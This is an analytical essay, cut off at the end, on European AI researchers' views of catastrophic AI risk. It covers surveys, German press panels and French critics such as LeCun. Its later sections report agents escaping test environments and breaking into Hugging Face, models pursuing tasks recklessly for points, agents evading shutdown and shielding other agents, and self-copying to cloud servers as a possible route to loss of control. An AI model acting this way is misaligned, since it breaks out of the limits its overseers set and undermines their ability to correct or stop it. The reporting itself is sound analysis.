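In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a large preprint site to complete a questionnaire. About 7.6% began it and 5.3% finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses. UCL's Centre for Responsible Innovation published the first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025.

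This survey did record where respondents work. Of the 3,765 who named a country, 29% were in the European Union, 25% in the United States and 11% in the United Kingdom. That is roughly 1,090 researchers in the EU, far more than have signed any of the open letters.

One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The UCL team sorted the replies into about 50 categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse in general (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and alignment and control for 4.0%. Together with advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), these made up at most about one in ten replies, since a single reply could fall into several categories.

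In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because each person could name only one worry. Someone who puts a 5% chance on extinction may well name disinformation instead, because it is already happening. The replies show that extinction is the main worry of few researchers, but not how many have it as a lesser worry. They are compatible with the medians that Grace and colleagues found. Some of the 10.6% who named malicious use may also have had catastrophic attacks in mind.

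According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as about equal and 9% saw more risks. Asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Much of the disagreement about extinction may therefore be about whether AGI is coming.

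None of these results are reported separately for the EU and the United States. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between researchers in Britain and the rest on any major issue. The questionnaire was only in English, which probably matters little for people who publish in English but could have put off some researchers in France or Spain.

### A survey from Aachen and a panel of risk specialists

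Germany has something close to a national study. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University, compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Participants rated short scenarios about the future of AI, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". The experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but saw less risk and more benefit in them.

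The German experts were more optimistic about AI than laypeople, but that doesn't mean they are relaxed about it. The UCL team found the same optimism among researchers worldwide. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, which leaves about 25 experts per scenario, too few to say much about any single one. The survey also recruited its experts through scientific networks rather than at random. There seems to be no published survey of AI researchers on catastrophic risk for France, the Netherlands or Switzerland. Polls of the French public exist, but they don't measure what researchers think.

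The newest large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), has many European participants and gives much higher estimates. It surveyed 272 experts, 79% of them from Europe or North America, in three rounds between September and November 2025, and showed them one another's answers between rounds. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk if governments and companies took no new measures. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the estimate was 21.5%.

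These numbers come from a different question, in which a catastrophe could be a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, far short of extinction. The participants were specialists in AI risk, including policy advisers, and each rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a panel may be more worried than other experts. Their main results also combine participants from all regions.

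### Knowing the arguments and fearing the outcome

If Europeans turn out to be less worried, it may be because they have read less of the safety literature, most of which comes from America and Britain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for a link between reading less of this literature and worrying less, but it has no regional figures. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly doctoral students and researchers who had published machine-learning papers, about 10% of those he emailed.

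Many respondents were unfamiliar with the terms used in arguments about AI risk. Asked about "instrumental convergence", the power-seeking argument, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers). Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

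Field suggests that some scepticism stems more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. It could just as well be that people who find the subject silly don't read about it, while those who are already worried do. A third possibility is that professional safety researchers account for much of the link between familiarity and concern. They made up about a tenth of the sample, knew all the terms and almost unanimously rejected the claim that the risks are overstated.

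Field also ran a small experiment. He gave each participant one of four texts at random, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and asked for their opinions before and after. The texts made no significant difference. This was a weak test, because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached this stage, but the result doesn't support the idea that explaining the argument to sceptics would persuade them.

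Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it, and the paper warns that worry may be what made them think. (Another table in the same paper shows a much wider gap, but it conflicts with the medians given elsewhere in the paper, so it is better left aside.)

Field's figures also show that the word "sceptic" can mislead. In his sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, and a journalist could truthfully quote the same person either as concerned about the risks or as sceptical of them.

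### Are Europeans more sceptical than Americans?

The surveys don't support the common claim that European AI researchers view catastrophic risk differently from American ones. Where Grace and colleagues compare the two regions directly, the medians are identical. The Greek researchers surveyed in 2013 gave answers within two points of those from a group that included many Americans. The only regional contrast in any of the surveys is between Asia and the rest of the world.

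The equal medians make it unlikely that typical researchers from the two regions are far apart, at least if region means place of study, but they don't show that there is no difference. The very worried minority could still be larger in America, and people who work in Paris or Tübingen could differ from people who only studied there. The medians also cover only one meaning of "sceptical". A European might give the same 5% as an American colleague but be much less inclined to talk about it, or think that it matters less than discrimination by today's systems. Such differences would appear in speeches and newspapers but not in a probability estimate.

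The answers are also getting old. Grace and colleagues did their fieldwork in 2023 and the UCL team did theirs in mid-2024, both before reasoning models arrived. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems have since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Opinion may have shifted since the surveys, but this is not certain. Between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years did not change.

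### What a decisive survey would need

A survey designed to settle the matter would sample researchers in Europe and North America from the same conferences, group them by where they work now, and record where they studied. It could then compare Europeans who stayed with Europeans who left. It would ask about misuse and loss of control separately. It would also ask for probabilities, include an open question about worries, and ask what governments should do, because people can agree on one of these and differ on the rest. It would publish the full distribution of answers for each region. It would also follow up with a random sample of the people who ignored the first invitation, by offering more money or phoning them, to find out whether they think differently.

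A survey large enough to compare American and European researchers is feasible. If 41% of American researchers put the risk at 10% or more, as respondents did on one of the extinction questions, and the true European share were 31%, a survey would need about 360 respondents from each region to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap. At the 15% response rate of Grace and colleagues, that would require about 2,400 invitations per region. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,500 respondents from each region. Separate results for Germany and France would need samples of that size in each country, which may be more than the big conferences can supply.

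An easier first step would be to split the existing UCL answers by place of work. The survey had about 1,090 respondents in the EU and 940 in the United States, which is probably enough to show whether one group names existential risk twice as often as the other.

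## Researchers in Germany in press briefings, hearings and lectures

Researchers in Germany have explained the reasons for their views on catastrophic AI risk at length to journalists, at events organised by Science Media Center Germany. The centre, a non-profit with an editorial office in Cologne, gives reporters quick access to scientists when new or disputed findings make headlines. An association of science journalists proposed the centre, and the Klaus Tschira Foundation provided the first funding.

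Four Science Media Center Germany events show how the debate has developed since the open letters and, because several people took part more than once, who changed their mind. The centre's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023) records a panel on AGI and alignment held on 1 December 2023. The next panel, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), met in August 2025, a week after OpenAI presented GPT-5. By the time of the centre's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), in August 2026, AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into outside systems. About three weeks later, nine people sent the centre written statements on whether AI development should slow down, which it published as Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues' *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (2026).

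### Who gets asked

Thirteen people filled the 19 places at these four events. Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen and Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt appeared three times each, and Thilo Hagendorff of Stuttgart and Jonas Geiping of Tübingen twice each. Together, these four men filled ten of the 19 places. A service that promises quick comment needs people who can explain a subject in German at short notice, and it has good reason to call them again if they do it well.

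The centre also seems to seek a range of views. In 2023 the moderator asked Jessica Heesen, who studies media ethics and the philosophy of technology in Tübingen, for the ethical perspective. He asked Hoos whether AGI research was dangerous and needed more regulation. Hoos had signed the extinction statement six months earlier, so the moderator probably had some idea of what he would say. Kersting said that he was partly playing the "opposite pole" to move the discussion along, and he said so again in 2026. One panellist in four supporting a ban therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of German researchers support one, and the participants may have sounded further apart than they were.

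The centre said it had asked "AI researchers" for the September 2026 group, but the nine members include two lawyers, Matthias Kettemann and Silja Vöneky (who had signed the pause letter), and a virologist, Simon Wain-Hobson. Wain-Hobson's opinion is not evidence of what people who build AI systems think, though he may well have useful things to say about restraining dangerous experiments. These events are poor material for counting opinions but much better for following an argument, because the speakers had an hour and colleagues who could object.

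### A ban on something far away

German researchers had disagreed about the pause letter from the start. Hoos supported it, while Urs Gasser, who works on technology policy at the Technical University of Munich, and Georg Rehm, a language-technology researcher at DFKI, opposed it.

By December 2023 the subject was in the news again, because OpenAI had just dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, and there were rumours about a secret algorithm called Q*. The three computer scientists on the panel agreed that AGI was a long way off. Kersting remarked that ChatGPT, which had turned one the day before, still couldn't blow out a birthday candle, and said he didn't expect to see AGI in his lifetime. Marcus Liwicki, who leads a machine-learning group at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, based his argument mainly on cost. He said that well-known predictions of superhuman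 AI by the 2040s assumed far cheaper data storage than anyone had, and that the energy needs would be enormous.

Hoos agreed about how far off AGI was, but told Science Media Center Germany that research that aims to create it "should be banned. Full stop." He thought society was unprepared to handle AGI responsibly, however near or far it might be. He said a robot able to do every job in a factory would make an already unequal world much more unequal, and people who draw much of their sense of purpose from being useful would lose it. He also saw no technical reason why progress should stop once machines had matched people. At that point he would worry a great deal about loss of control, because an intelligent system could get around its built-in safeguards.

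Hoos made the loss-of-control argument briefly, though he didn't think the danger was close. He said people shouldn't wait to take asteroid impacts seriously until astronomers have found the one that will hit in three years.

Kersting answered that nobody discusses asteroid impacts as if they mattered as much as climate change, but the open letters had put a hypothetical AGI on the same level as climate change. He feared that people were increasingly doing this to distract from other things, or to throw "smoke grenades". He would rather work on the problems of present systems.

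Hoos conceded most of this. He said there were far more urgent problems than AGI, and that he was seriously worried about what generative AI might do to the many elections of 2024. He agreed that AGI should not dominate public debate, but he considered it legitimate and wise for some AI researchers to think about it, just as it is good that some people at NASA think about asteroids.

After that concession, they mostly agreed about attention but still differed over the ban. The diversion argument works well against a newspaper that writes about extinction every week and never about biased hiring software, but much less well against a few dozen specialists. As a general objection to the warnings, it would need evidence that concern about AGI takes attention or money away from present harms, and nobody on the panel offered any. Such concern could also reduce present harms, since a rule that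 lets outsiders test large models would help with both kinds of problem. The argument has nevertheless persisted. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Weltuntergang durch KI* (2026) asked that September whether doomsday scenarios distract from the real dangers.

Hoos pointed out that his own comparison has a weakness, because one could argue on philosophical grounds that the chance of AGI is zero, and nobody thinks that about an asteroid impact. Astronomers can also count craters and follow orbits, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. The comparison is a good reason to have some people monitor the risk, but it doesn't help a government decide how many.

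Kersting tried to argue that the chance is zero. He said that if AGI means a system that solves any task, it cannot exist, because logic contains truths that nobody will be able to prove. This is a sound objection to an all-knowing machine, but it doesn't rule out one that matches people, who can't prove those truths either. Kersting seems to have seen this, because he went straight on to the human-level definition of AGI and objected to that on legal grounds.

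### The comparison with cloning

Germany prohibits human cloning. Kersting saw no difference between cloning a person biologically and doing it with silicon circuits, so he concluded that researchers in Germany were not allowed to achieve AGI, although he wanted to know what lawyers thought. Hoos also used cloning to explain how his ban could work. He said that nobody in Germany would get public funding or a post at a public institution to work on cloning humans, and that probably no biotechnology company would employ them to do it. Society could treat research aimed at AGI the same way, he suggested.

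Kersting's version is unconvincing as a reading of existing law, because the German cloning ban concerns human embryos, and a machine that can do what people do isn't a copy of anyone. Hoos's version is better, because cloning shows that a country can ban a line of research before anyone has succeeded at it.

The ban's scope would be hard to define. Cloning a person is a recognisable act, but a company training a better language model might be working towards AGI or towards a better office assistant, with the same computers and largely the same methods. Since Hoos wanted to ban research according to its aim, a company could continue the same work and stop calling it AGI. Kersting warned against something similar on the same panel, saying people should not reject a thing and then do it under another name.

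Hoos himself gave another reason for doubt in 2025, when he told Science Media Center Germany that even the people who train large models usually don't know exactly what those models will be able to do. If so, developers could create AGI without aiming to. A limit on models' capabilities, or on the computing power used to train them, would avoid this problem better than a ban on trying to build AGI. Such a limit would also have to apply in the United States, where the largest developers are.

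### Science fiction and marketing

Heesen rejected the extinction scenario. She gave the example of an AI that, when asked for a lung cancer remedy, starts killing everyone, because without people there is no lung cancer. She said she had no idea how that was supposed to work and called it completely unrealistic science fiction. She also wondered why a superintelligence should be malicious.

Heesen is right that the story leaves out every practical step between the request and the deaths. But the story doesn't depend on malice. It crudely illustrates a system reaching its goal by means its user never wanted, and Heesen took that possibility seriously when the outcome was not apocalyptic. A few minutes later she told Science Media Center Germany that AI systems already have some autonomy, that they can get out of control, and that there can be feedback loops nobody controls. She regarded this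 as a question of product safety, as with surgical robots. Her disagreement with Hoos was therefore largely about how bad the outcome could get. Product-safety law is a good answer to harm that comes after a product goes on sale, but a less obvious one when a system does its damage while the developer is still testing it, as happened in 2026.

She also objected that alignment is partly a marketing term. She said much of what OpenAI presented under that name was old. Ethicists had long demanded that developers think about side effects from the start, and computer science had an established field of research on fairness, accountability and transparency, which the company seemed to ignore. In her view, OpenAI imagined a monster and conveniently supplied the tools against it. She distrusted talk of "human values" because right-wing populists have human values too. Hoos agreed with her that the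 right question is whose values a system should follow.

A commercial motive may explain why a company exaggerates, but not why Hoos, who sells no chatbot, worried about loss of control, or why 33 other academics on the continent signed the extinction statement. Kersting remarked that Elon Musk had called for a six-month pause and had his own system six months later. That likewise damages Musk's credibility more than the letter's reasoning.

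The suspicion is more useful when a company hints at a breakthrough and publishes nothing. Kersting refused to discuss Q* because nothing was known about it beyond its two-symbol name, and Hoos said it was "marketing hot air" until someone showed him what it could do. Whose values a system should follow is also a good question, but the technical problem comes first, because even if people agreed on the right values, developers would still have to make a system follow them.

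Others on the panel had interests too. Kersting disclosed in his closing remarks that he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models that was lobbying over the AI Act at the time. He had spoken in favour of regulation throughout, so the investment doesn't account for his views, but he was right to mention it. Hoos, who works on automated reasoning and methods for automating machine learning, complained that logical AI gets too little attention compared with language models, and asked journalists to report more on smaller, more economical systems. These interests are tiny compared with OpenAI's, but they are still a reason to check the panel's technical predictions, which is now possible.

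### How the forecasts held up

The moderator asked how anyone would notice that AGI had arrived, and Hoos gave two tests. One was the Turing test, in which a person chats with a machine and a human and has to say which is which. He cited a new paper that found chatbots were not close to passing. Less than two years later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that judges who chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Such short conversations may not meet Hoos's condition that a system pass convincingly. Still, he had named passing the test as a signal that it was time to think seriously about AGI, and this result came sooner than he seemed to expect.

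Hoos's other test was driving. He said that any sensible AGI should manage what a 17-year-old can learn, and that all real experts agreed fully autonomous driving was not close. In August 2025, according to JARA's *Disillusionment in the US*, he still counted autonomous driving among the American projects that were failing to meet expectations, and warned of an AI bubble. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several had driven into a construction closure. Hoos was too pessimistic about city taxis but still right about cars that can drive anywhere. Robotaxis are also specialised machines, so their success is weaker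 evidence of approaching AGI than his test suggested.

Logic and mathematics are the most important case because two panels disagreed about them in some detail. In 2023 Liwicki described language models as statistical systems that reproduce what they have read. He said a model trained on enough mathematics exams would eventually be able to do mathematics, but that this was not intelligence. Hoos said ChatGPT could draw logical conclusions only in a very limited way, and that nobody had yet sensibly combined language models with the specialised AI systems that are extremely good at logic.

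In 2025 he was firmer, telling Science Media Center Germany that computer programs should be correct, secure and efficient, and that language models had great problems with all three. He saw no way that scaling or gradual improvement would ever enable them to reason rigorously. Michael Franke, a linguist and computer scientist in Tübingen, added the example of a small model that learns the legal moves in chess from being trained on games. The model would need almost complete retraining to learn an invented new piece, which a person who plays chess can learn from two or three examples.

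Hagendorff disagreed. He thought the disappointment over GPT-5 was a change of mood and that the trend of the past three or four years mattered more, and he warned against statements of the form "X doesn't work yet". Larger models had already acquired unplanned abilities, including learning from a handful of examples, so he wasn't sure Franke's chess problem would last. Machine-written code might be insecure and inefficient now, but he thought anyone who extended the trend had to conclude that it would one day be clearly better than code written by people.

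He has turned out to be right on this point. In August 2026 Geiping told Science Media Center Germany that reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for solving very many practice tasks, had given models that could not do mathematics a very good, university-level understanding of it. Two months later OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). No training data contained that proof, so Liwicki's description no longer fits. The same month Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This is close to the task that Hoos had seen no way to achieve.

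He was partly right. Classical logical software checks these proofs step by step, so the success comes from the combination he said was missing in 2023. Rewarding a model for solving problems is also more than making it larger. But he was wrong to rule out gradual improvements of every kind.

Liwicki also said in passing that it would be a different matter if Q* could solve cryptographic problems. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack, found by Anthropic's model and one researcher, that effectively halved the key strength of a proposed signature standard. Kersting had instead stressed physical skill, saying that a system can explain how to bake a pizza but can't bake one. None of these results contradict him.

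A researcher who misjudged AI capabilities may still be right about risk. Hoos based his proposed ban on society's lack of preparation, and told the 2025 panel that it would be a catastrophe, "to put it mildly", if AGI became available the day after tomorrow. If AGI is closer than he believed, his argument becomes more urgent. Kersting has more to revise, because his diversion argument depended partly on AGI being remote.

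### After the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported similar cases. More than 1,000 experts then called for a way to put the brakes on AI, according to Spektrum's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. When the centre held its next briefing on 25 August, the speakers could discuss loss of control with actual events in front of them. (The transcript is an uncorrected machine version, so its exact wording deserves some caution.)

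Kersting argued against both euphoria and alarmism. He acknowledged the danger of misuse, but said that evidence on how much harm or benefit language models bring was still at an early stage. He also reminded journalists that AI companies preparing to go public wanted to make money. He disliked the term "break out" because it suggests that a system knows it is locked in. He thought the companies had greatly reduced their safety measures, and said that if a car in a crash test drove through the wall and hit a spectator, people would ask about the safety precautions rather than marvel at how capable the car was.

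Kersting's comparison rightly places responsibility on the people who ran the test, but it leaves out that the test environment had been strong enough for earlier models. Geiping, who leads a research group on safe and efficient learning at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck institute in Tübingen, answered that the incidents did have to do with the models' ability. Models from six months earlier could work on a task for only a few hours, he said, while the new ones searched persistently for weaknesses for days or weeks. He added that OpenAI had perhaps bought a cheaper test environment than it should have, because six months earlier nobody imagined that a model could get out of it.

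Kersting also said that Anthropic had explicitly told its models to try to get out. But according to the company's own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A company has little reason to invent such a finding against its own product. Geiping described similar records from the British government's safety institute, in which a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation, noticed that its surroundings looked like the real internet, hesitated, and went ahead because it could earn points.

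When Geiping said that the models had been "motivated" to solve their test tasks, Kersting objected that models have no motivation, because he thought the word implied self-interest and some kind of self-awareness. Geiping was willing to drop it. He said one could just as well call using the internet an instrumental goal, a step towards solving the task, and he thought the choice of words mattered little for what the system does. Kersting has a point about newspapers, whose readers may well picture a machine that wants its freedom. But Geiping's answer is enough on the risk itself, because the power-seeking argument requires only that a system choose steps that serve its task, and these agents did so. However, they did it to get a test score, which is a much narrower aim than gathering power in general.

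Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, took a position between the two. She believed that risk comes from how a model's abilities are combined with a use, rather than from greater ability alone. A few years ago nobody would have given a language model internet access and thousands of tools. This is a helpful correction because it gives companies and authorities something to control besides the model. But ability and use are linked, since companies give agents more access because the agents have become good enough to use it. Lauscher herself expected agents' autonomy to keep rising strongly because developers see a lot of money in it.

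Kersting returned to his pizza example, which he had used in 2023 to illustrate what AI could not do. This time he used it to argue for calm. A model that can describe how to bake a pizza still has no oven, and one that can describe how to make a biological weapon has no arms or laboratory, so society can decide what to connect it to. That is sensible advice for factories and hospitals, but it helps less against misuse, where a person can do the physical work, and hardly at all against hacking, which requires no physical work.

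The moderator asked Geiping what loss of control would look like in practice. He answered that a model with access to the internet and to the server it runs on might copy itself to a rented cloud computer, and its developers would then have lost it. "We haven't lost a model yet", he said, but he called the possibility a question for the coming year. He also pointed out that the incidents of the previous two months had caused no damage, and that better monitoring could solve the particular problems behind them. OpenAI had barely monitored its internal agents, partly because monitoring costs money.

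He was less reassuring about the training. These models are valuable because they can solve problems of any kind, and he thought it hard to separate that ability from solving problems when nobody wants them to. Alignment training shows a model many examples of good behaviour in the hope that it will behave similarly in new situations, but he said this doesn't give it an unbreakable rule. Kersting thought this too pessimistic and mentioned his group's work on combining neural networks with explicit rules, though he didn't claim it was always the solution.

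Kersting's general attitude had changed little since 2023. He still favoured regulation and feared that Germany talked too much about risks, comparing the country to 84 million football coaches who comment from the touchline while others play. He was helping to develop an open language model, so he had a stake in more Germans working on AI. But he now called "considerable" harm from language models possible and argued strongly for a German AI safety institute on the British model. In 2023 he had described AGI risk mainly as a distraction, but by 2026 he wanted an independent public body to examine the kinds of incidents that people worried about loss of control had warned of.

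### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Euronews' *Anthropic-Chef Amodei* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted AI companies to slow development because of the risks of superintelligence. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face as one reason. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, he proposed giving outside teams largely unrestricted access to the leading American companies' development and safety work. Democratic countries would agree on common rules, perhaps requiring a certificate for any model able to escape the usual test environments, as proof that it was aligned well enough almost certainly not to do so. Governments would coordinate the pace of development worldwide, with restraint in using AI to improve AI and a possible halt if dangers appeared. Export controls on chips would keep authoritarian states from overtaking everyone else. OpenAI and Google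 agreed with many of these points.

German responses combined interest with suspicion. Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026) reported the developers' warnings alongside the view of other experts that such scenarios were exaggerated. In *Experten halten KI-Auslöschungsszenario für unrealistisch* (2026), several experts said that a runaway AI threatening humanity's existence was not currently a realistic scenario, which leaves open what they expect later. In *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, the Weizenbaum-Institut interviewed Sebastian Koth, who studies digital markets, about why companies would demand rules that might restrict them. The Science Media Center told journalists that the companies had an interest in publicity and in protecting themselves from the consequences of incidents by warning of them in advance.

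This is Heesen's marketing argument again, but it is now harder to make. In 2023 the danger OpenAI described was imaginary, and so were the benefits of its remedy. In 2026 the companies were admitting that their own systems had broken into other people's, which is hard to explain as marketing. They may still hope for rules that favor them over their competitors, and that would be a reason to examine each proposal. But inspections by outsiders with full access don't obviously benefit the companies being inspected.

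Philipp Hennig, Geiping, Björn Ommer, Hoos and Kersting were among the nine people who sent the centre statements. According to the centre's summary, the researchers found Amodei's approach sensible but thought his proposals needed more detail and scrutiny and should use existing regulatory structures. They considered the risks real but barely quantifiable. The summary smooths over differences, so not every view in it can be attributed to each researcher. Even so, the mood it conveys is very different from that of December 2023, when the moderator felt obliged to explain why one could discuss superintelligence at all without being accused of hiding other problems.

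Hagendorff's own statement shows the clearest change. In August 2025 he had told Science Media Center Germany that alignment was "a fairly successful technical undertaking". He had also said that governments didn't need to organise the testing of models because the dangers were probably not yet big enough, though state testing might become necessary later. His group had got GPT-5 to produce instructions for Molotov cocktails and other forbidden material, but he still judged it a very safe model overall because it was hard to trick.

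Thirteen months later, he called the alignment problem unsolved and said that development was moving too fast for safety checks to keep up. He also noted that Germany had no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense. His earlier judgement was mostly about what a chatbot says and this one mostly about what an agent does, so they conflict less than they seem to. But he had clearly become more worried, and the title of his research group had changed from the ethics of generative AI to AI safety.

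He expected people to lose control gradually rather than through a machine uprising. In his view, they hand decisions to systems whose output nobody checks in detail, and at some point they lack the time and the technical means to take those decisions back. In experiments, agents already get around shutdown commands, protect other agents from shutdown and pursue goals beyond their instructions. The damage stays small while their access is limited and grows as it expands. He considered the Hugging Face incident an example of this pattern rather than an outlier. He thought a chain of small incidents, each giving away a little more control, was likely and a sudden, large takeover unlikely.

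This account does not depend on one machine overpowering everyone, which is the weakest part of the popular story. It also fits the events of 2026 better than either Heesen's lung-cancer machine or the claim that such talk is only science fiction. Its difficulty is that small incidents provoke reactions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised more monitoring, companies called for rules and Kersting called for an institute, so each failure may also lead people to take back some control. Hagendorff would presumably answer that competition works against this. He thought Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown contradicted itself because Amodei made the slowdown conditional on the United States extending its lead over China, and an arms race is hard to reconcile with coordination.

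Hagendorff also rejected the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He called such figures "spurious precision", since no method leads to 10% and no data support it. This criticism of the number is hard to answer. But he also called a sudden takeover unlikely and a gradual loss of control likely, and he had no more data for these forecasts than others have for their percentages.

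## Researchers in France in op-eds, books and a government commission

French researchers have argued about catastrophic AI risk mainly in books, newspaper articles and social media posts. The French government appointed two of the best-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Luc Julia, to an AI commission that had to take a position on the risk of human extinction in an official report.

Only some of the people who dominate this debate hold research posts in France. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Raja Chatila are computer scientists at Sorbonne University, Chatila as a professor emeritus, and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi studies machine learning at École Polytechnique. LeCun has his own company and a chair in New York. Julia is an engineer who worked for Apple and Samsung before becoming chief scientific officer at Renault. Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician who moved from academic research into science popularisation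 and campaigning. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie heads an advocacy organisation, though he also teaches.

### LeCun on what language models lack

LeCun argues that today's language models cannot do what a dangerous agent would have to do, and that engineers can build safety into the later systems that could.

To support the first claim, he lists four abilities that he thinks language models lack or have only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, remembering over long periods, reasoning and planning. He also argues that errors accumulate because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and errors are independent and permanent, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens stays correct 37% of the time and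 one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time, so long plans should almost always fail.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that a model can't correct its mistakes is wrong. A model can find and fix a mistake by rereading its work, running its code or submitting a proof to a checking program. Models now do this routinely, which is how they can work on one task for days.

His other argument is about data. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 50 times as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. This explains well why robots still struggle in kitchens, but a system doesn't need that understanding of the physical world to break into a server, and several of the worrying scenarios take place entirely on computers.

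LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a wish for power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans want to dominate because evolution shaped them as social animals, and that machines have no such history. Stuart Russell objected at the time that a machine could resist people without a drive to dominate. He argued that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off. LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that people could correct a bad objective much as lawmakers correct a bad law.

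### Safety by design

The second half of LeCun's case concerns safeguards. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system with a world model, which predicts the outcome of each possible action, and a cost module, which scores those outcomes. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. Some costs come from the task, and others are guardrails that the designers fix in advance and the system cannot change. A household robot would look for the quickest way to clear the table, but would reject any plan that it predicted would bring a knife near a person.

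LeCun considers this safer than the current practice of training a model on examples of good behaviour and hoping that it behaves well in new situations. His guardrails would apply to every decision, so no cleverly worded request could override them. In August 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun called the idea a simplified version of his own and named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails.

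A rule about knives is fairly easy to write down, but empathy is hard to specify, and a planner that optimizes its designers' formula for empathy will find the cases the formula gets wrong. It will also act on any mistake in its world model that makes a harmful plan look harmless. The architecture usefully gives engineers a place to put the right objective, but finding that objective is most of the alignment problem. Nobody has built a system of this kind that rivals the leading language models, so the claim that it would be safe remains untested.

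LeCun's two claims are also in tension. He argues that language models are harmless because they cannot plan or understand the world, but his company, AMI Labs, aims to build machines that can. If it succeeds, he will lose his first reason for calm and have to rely entirely on the guardrails.

LeCun has been far less patient with the people who issue warnings than with their arguments. While still at Meta, he called them "apocalyptic cults", according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He was responding to messages from an online group that campaigns for a pause, in which people described months of grief and trouble sleeping. He accepted that fear is no reason to dismiss a risk, since it can make people look for solutions. But he thought prophecies of doom made most people feel helpless. He also thought it had become necessary to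 oppose a small number of radicals with rich donors, because they had gained major influence over regulators.

The distress seems to have been real and is a good reason to speak carefully about extinction, but it has no bearing on whether the risk exists. The point about donors is fair, if limited, since American foundations do pay for much of the safety field. But it came from an executive of a company with far more money and lobbyists than the groups he was criticising.

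In November 2025, Anthropic reported that state-linked Chinese hackers had used its model to automate much of a spying campaign. When an American senator responded by calling for urgent regulation, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that would drive freely available models off the market. In 2026, LeCun still had "zero concerns" about human extinction.

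### Two books against the myth

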